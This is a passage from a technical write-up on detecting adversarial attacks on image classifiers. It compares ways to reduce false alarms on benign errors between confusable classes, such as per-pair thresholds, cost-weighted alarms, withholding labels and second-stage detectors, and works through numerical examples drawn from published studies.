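A detector that takes only the image as input, without the label or the classifier's internal activity, can't respond directly to a misclassification. It should flag a cat labelled "cat" about as often as a cat labelled "dog", unless the images that the classifier gets wrong also look unusual. This makes such detectors attractive when the goal is to detect only attacks. The clearest example above is PixelDefend, which scores an image by its probability. Its AUROCs were 0.98 for PGD and 0.99 for Carlini-Wagner, so detecting attacks doesn't always require the label.

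Leaving natural errors out of the training data did not have the same effect for AdvCheck or for Gorbett and Blanchard's support vector machine. Both detectors use the classifier's internal activity, where misclassifications may look similar whatever their cause. A detector's input seems to matter more here than its training examples.

Detectors that look for traces of an attack in the pixels are least useful when the perturbation is small. PixelDefend's score had an AUROC of only 0.59 on DeepFool images, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It should also raise false alarms on some photographs that the classifier labels correctly, because noise or bad compression can make them look improbable.

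## Reducing false alarms on confusable class pairs

The simplest way to stop a detector flagging cats that the classifier labels "dog" is to improve the classifier so it makes this mistake less often. This leaves the detector as good at catching attacks as before, so it makes sense to try it first. The other remedies change which alarms the system raises or what it does with them, and most let some attacks or errors through.

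### Fewer errors

The pair score shows which classes to start with. Checking their test labels shows which errors are real, but it doesn't stop any alarms. Wrong training labels do more damage because the classifier learns from them.

If nobody needs to tell two classes apart, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", the system can merge them by adding their probabilities. For the long-haired cat, 0.42 for cat and 0.56 for dog become 0.98 for "cat or dog", so the error and the low confidence disappear. In the running example, merging cats and dogs would remove 110 of the 500 errors. The merged system would also miss an attack that changes the prediction from cat to dog, so merging is acceptable only where such an attack does no harm.

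If the distinction between two confusable classes matters, the usual remedy is to train the network on more images of both. More data barely reduced the success of ordinary attacks in the 2018 experiments by Stutz and colleagues, so the system would still need a detector, but fewer benign errors would reach it. Some false alarms may remain, because the retrained network could correctly label a long-haired cat "cat" but by a margin small enough to trigger the detector. The tester should therefore count alarms on all images of the two classes, including those the network now classifies correctly.

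Xiong and colleagues correct a network without collecting more images. They score each image against short phrases such as "shade of purple" and fit a simple linear model that imitates the network on its most confused classes. They delete the phrases that push validation images towards wrong labels, then train the network to match the corrected linear model on those classes and its own earlier output on the rest. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where one network's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 83.6%. Gains averaged about one percentage point across datasets.

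Choosing the right phrases explains only part of the gain. On the flower collection, the method raised the same network's accuracy from 94.28% to 95.36%, but deleting phrases at random also raised it to 94.72%. The method worked much worse when Xiong and colleagues applied it to every class instead of a small group of classes. They measured accuracy, not false alarms, so the effect on a detector is unknown.

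### A separate threshold for each pair

Most detectors use one threshold for all inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which covers vision-language models, counts how many attack-related features an image activates and sets the threshold to flag a chosen share of clean images, such as 2%. This controls the average false-alarm rate, but a detector that flags 2% of clean images overall could still flag a fifth of the clean cat images that the classifier labels "dog".

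Some detection rules, such as the one in *GAT*, allow a separate threshold for each predicted label, although *GAT*'s evaluation used the same threshold for every label. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) computes a limit on the logits for each class. This takes one pass through the training images and is easy to repeat when new data arrive, but the paper acknowledges that an attacker can keep the logits below these limits. With one threshold per label, every image labelled "dog" also gets the same threshold, whether the likely alternative is a cat or a frog.

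Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, set a threshold for each pair of classes. Their log-odds test adds random noise to an image and measures whether another class gains on the predicted one. It works as follows:

1. For an image x with predicted label y, take each other class z and compute the logit difference f_yz(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x), which is the log-odds of z against y.
2. Add noise η and compute the change, g_yz = f_yz(x + η) − f_yz(x).
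3. Subtract the mean μ_yz of this change and divide by its standard deviation σ_yz, both measured on unaltered training images of class y. Average the result over many noise samples to get the standardised score s_yz.
4. Raise an alarm if s_yz reaches the threshold τ_yz for any class z.

Roth and colleagues expected noise to undo part of an attack and move the logits back towards the true class. They standardise the logit changes separately for each pair of classes because noise raises some classes' logits relative to others even on clean images. Suppose that on clean dog images, noise raises the cat logit relative to the dog logit by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and raises the frog logit by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A gain of 1.0 is then one standard deviation above the mean for cat but 4.5 above it for frog. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations for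 both pairs, only the frog gain raises an alarm.

The test flagged 0.2% to 1.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 94% to 99% of PGD attacks, depending on the network. Roth and colleagues give no separate rate for benign misclassifications. If the clean images included them, the test flagged at most 5.3% of those made by the least accurate network, which mislabelled 26.5% of test images and had 1.4% of its clean images flagged. An attack that accounted for the noise reduced detection on the most accurate network to 71%, with 4.5% of clean images flagged. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, later defeated the test with an attack designed against it.

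Thresholds can be set by pair with other scores too. At the running example's alarm rate of 43%, the 110 errors between cats and dogs produce about 47 alarms. Raising the threshold for this pair enough to lower the rate to 20% would leave 22. It would also reduce alarms on correctly labelled cats and dogs.

The relaxed threshold also applies to cats that have been attacked to look like dogs. Suppose the original threshold caught 90 of 100 such attacks. If the scores of errors and attacks follow normal distributions with the same spread, the relaxed threshold catches about 73. If errors and attacks have identical score distributions, the detection rate on these attacks falls from 43% to 20%, just as the alarm rate on errors does. Many attacks end up in confusable pairs anyway, and an attacker who knows about the relaxed threshold can target this pair.

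Setting a separate threshold for each class pair takes a lot of calibration data. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, but 1,000 classes form 999,000, and most of those will have no benign errors in any reasonable sample. Even for cats labelled "dog", a rate of 20% measured on 60 errors is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. It is more practical to set separate thresholds for the few worst pairs and use a common one for the rest.

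Any threshold can also stop working when the incoming images change. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) added random noise to benign images and kept only those whose label stayed the same. With noise of up to 8/255, a threshold set for 5% false positives still gave between 4% and 5%. At 32/255 it gave 17.5%, and a threshold set for 1% gave 12.4%. A noisier camera could therefore cancel the benefit of careful calibration.

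### Weighing alarms by harm

Mistaking a cat for a dog usually matters less than mistaking it for a truck. A detector can take this into account by comparing the expected cost of a wrong label with the cost of an alarm. If p_k is the probability that the true class is k, and C(k, y) is the cost of giving the label y to an image of class k, the detector raises an alarm when

Σ_k p_k C(k, y) > c,

where c is the cost of handling an alarm and C(y, y) is zero.

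Suppose c is 1, calling a cat a dog has a cost of 1, and calling a frog a dog has a cost of 5. The long-haired cat has probabilities of 0.42 for cat, 0.56 for dog and 0.02 for frog, which gives an expected cost of 0.52 and no alarm. If the probabilities of cat and frog were swapped, the expected cost would be 2.12 and the detector would raise an alarm. A detector based on confidence alone would treat both cases the same, because the confidence is 0.56 in each.

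The penalty for confusing two classes can come from a class hierarchy. Confusing a cat with a dog could have a penalty of 1 because both are mammals, a cat with a frog 2 because both are animals, and a cat with a truck 3 because they share only the top of the hierarchy. A hierarchy is easy to find for ImageNet, but it measures similarity, not harm, so the developer should set the penalties by hand for classes such as traffic signs.

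The formula handles benign errors better than attacks. An attacker who pushes the probability of "dog" above 99% makes the expected cost almost zero. The probabilities should therefore come from a separate model, or the system should run an attack detector alongside this rule.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) penalise rejections according to the size of the perturbation instead of the classes involved. The penalty for rejecting a slightly altered image is at least as large as for a heavily altered one, because the classifier might well have labelled the slightly altered image correctly. Under attacks designed to defeat their method, its total loss on CIFAR-10 was at least 7.3% lower than that of earlier methods. The result shows that a system can be trained to take rejection penalties into account, but not that penalties based on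 classes would work as well.

### Withholding doubtful labels

A system that withholds every doubtful label doesn't need to identify the cause of the doubt. Withholding a label is safer than reversing it, which creates more errors than it corrects when attacks are rare. The system still needs a score that is low for wrong labels and high for correct ones, and three methods train a network to produce one.

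**Confidence-calibrated adversarial training.** Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give attacked images their correct label with high confidence. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, teach it to become less confident as the perturbation grows. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to output

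λ × (true label) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^10.

With ten classes and a perturbation of a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35 and the target probability of the true class is 0.41. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. Stutz and colleagues found that the network also had low confidence on blends of two handwritten digits, which suggests that it may also have low confidence on photographs that fall between two classes.

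At test time, the system withholds any label whose confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is set to accept 99% of correctly classified benign images in a held-out set, so neither attacks nor benign errors affect it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of wrong labels from 10.1% of all labels to 6.7% of accepted labels. Per 10,000 images, the system withheld about 370 of the 1,010 wrong labels and 90 correct ones. An ordinary network made fewer errors before the threshold (8.3%), but the same rule withheld only about 13% of them, leaving 7.4% of accepted labels wrong.

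About four fifths of the 460 withheld benign labels were wrong, which suits a system meant to stop wrong labels but not one meant to flag only attacks. Protection against attacks was weaker. Under the strongest of many attacks designed to produce confident errors, 68% of accepted CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at the perturbation budget used in training. Ordinary adversarial training on batches of half clean images did slightly better, at 63%. The new method did better against L2 attacks, which neither network had trained on, with 52% of accepted labels wrong compared with 98% for ordinary adversarial training.

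*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases its score on t, the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. When the classifier's confidence c is above one half, t is above one half exactly when the predicted label is correct, because t equals c for a correct label and is at most 1 − c for a wrong one. This holds whether the error comes from an attack, a blurred lens or an ordinary photograph.

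A deployed system doesn't know the true class, so Pang and colleagues train a small network A to estimate t/c and use R = c × A as the score. If A is within ξ/2 of the right value, then:

- for a correct label, t/c is 1, so R is at least c(1 − ξ/2);
- for a wrong label, R is at most 1 − c(1 − ξ/2).

When c is above 1/(2 − ξ), the first number is above one half and the second is below it. The system can then withhold any label that has low confidence or an R below one half. For the long-haired cat, c is 0.56 and t is 0.42, so A should be 0.75. R stays below one half even if A is off by up to 0.1.

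The guarantee depends on A being accurate, which nobody can check on a new image without knowing its true class. It also covers only some inputs, about half of the attacked images in one experiment. In the main tests, Pang and colleagues used R alone. On clean CIFAR-10 images, R separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.857 for the confidence of a network with ordinary adversarial training. On images attacked with a budget of 8/255, R scored 0.776 and confidence scored 0.768. Adding R to confidence-calibrated training helped much more on clean images, where the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.909, but under attack it rose only from 0.637 to 0.662.

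*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) scores an image by its robust radius, the smallest L∞ change that alters its label. A small radius suggests an error. The paper's fastest estimate uses the FGSM direction and assumes the logits change linearly along it. If the dog logit leads the cat logit by 0.3 and the gap closes at a rate of 100 per unit of distance, the estimated radius is 0.003, less than one brightness step. A lead of 3 would give 0.03, or about eight steps. This method processed 825 images a second, compared with 952 for scoring by confidence alone.

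Adversarial training enlarges the radius of correct and incorrect classifications together, which doesn't necessarily make them easier to separate. Radius Aware Training (RAT) treats the two differently. When the network labels a training image correctly, RAT also trains it on the small change to the image that raises the loss most, which moves the boundary away. When the network gets the image wrong, RAT trains it on the small change that lowers the loss most, so a mistake close to the boundary carries little penalty. RAT needs only the ordinary training set, whereas a competing method used 300,000 extra images for CIFAR-10.

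On one CIFAR-10 network, RAT with the radius score reached an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.898 for an ordinary network's confidence. At a threshold that caught 95% of errors, it withheld 14% of correct labels, compared with 59% for the ordinary network. For 10,000 images, that still means withholding more than 1,300 correct labels to catch 228 errors. Treating errors differently may add little, because ordinary adversarial training with the same score reached 0.955. On ImageNet, the radius score had a lower AUROC (0.847) than an ordinary network's confidence (0.864).

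Yan and Weng designed the score for ordinary errors, and it could fail badly on attacks. Roth and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were on average farther from the nearest boundary than unaltered ones (an L2 distance of 0.37 versus 0.27). A rule that accepts images far from the boundary would tend to accept those attacks.

### A second stage for alarms

After withholding a doubtful label, the system can pass the image to a second detector that decides whether it looks like an attack. Suppose 10 attacks arrive with the 10,000 benign images in the running example, and the first stage flags 9 of the attacks and 500 of the benign images. If the second stage classifies 90% of the flagged attacks and 5% of the flagged benign images as attacks, the security team receives about 33 cases, of which 8 are real attacks. Without the second stage, the team would have to review 509 cases to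 find 9 attacks. The system withholds all 509 labels either way, so the attack that the second stage misses still does no damage through its label.

The 5% rate is harder to achieve here than on ordinary images, because the benign images that reach the second stage already look suspicious. Developers should test the second stage on images that the first stage flagged.

The second stage also needs different evidence from the first. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) trained the same kind of detector ten times and found that more clean inputs raised alarms in two, three or four of the runs than chance would explain. A second copy of the first detector would therefore probably repeat many of its mistakes. If the first stage uses confidence, a score based only on the pixels, such as PixelDefend's, is a better candidate for the second.

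### Matching the remedy to the target

| Remedy | Detector target it suits | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors through better labels or more data | Any | The classifier makes fewer errors on the pair, but the number of alarms on images of the two classes stays the same |
| Merged classes | Any, if the distinction doesn't matter | Someone downstream treats the two classes differently |
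| Pair thresholds | Attacks only | The detection rate for attacks within the pair falls as much as the alarm rate on errors |
| Alarms weighted by harm | Any wrong label, when some errors are worse than others | The added harm from accepted errors exceeds the savings from fewer alarms |
| Withholding doubtful labels | Any wrong label | Accepted labels are no more accurate than when the system withholds the same number by plain confidence |
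| Second stage | Three-way verdict | Attacks and benign errors with the same true and predicted classes get similar scores |

If a detector is meant to stop wrong labels, the higher threshold for cats and dogs makes it worse, because it misses 25 more errors.
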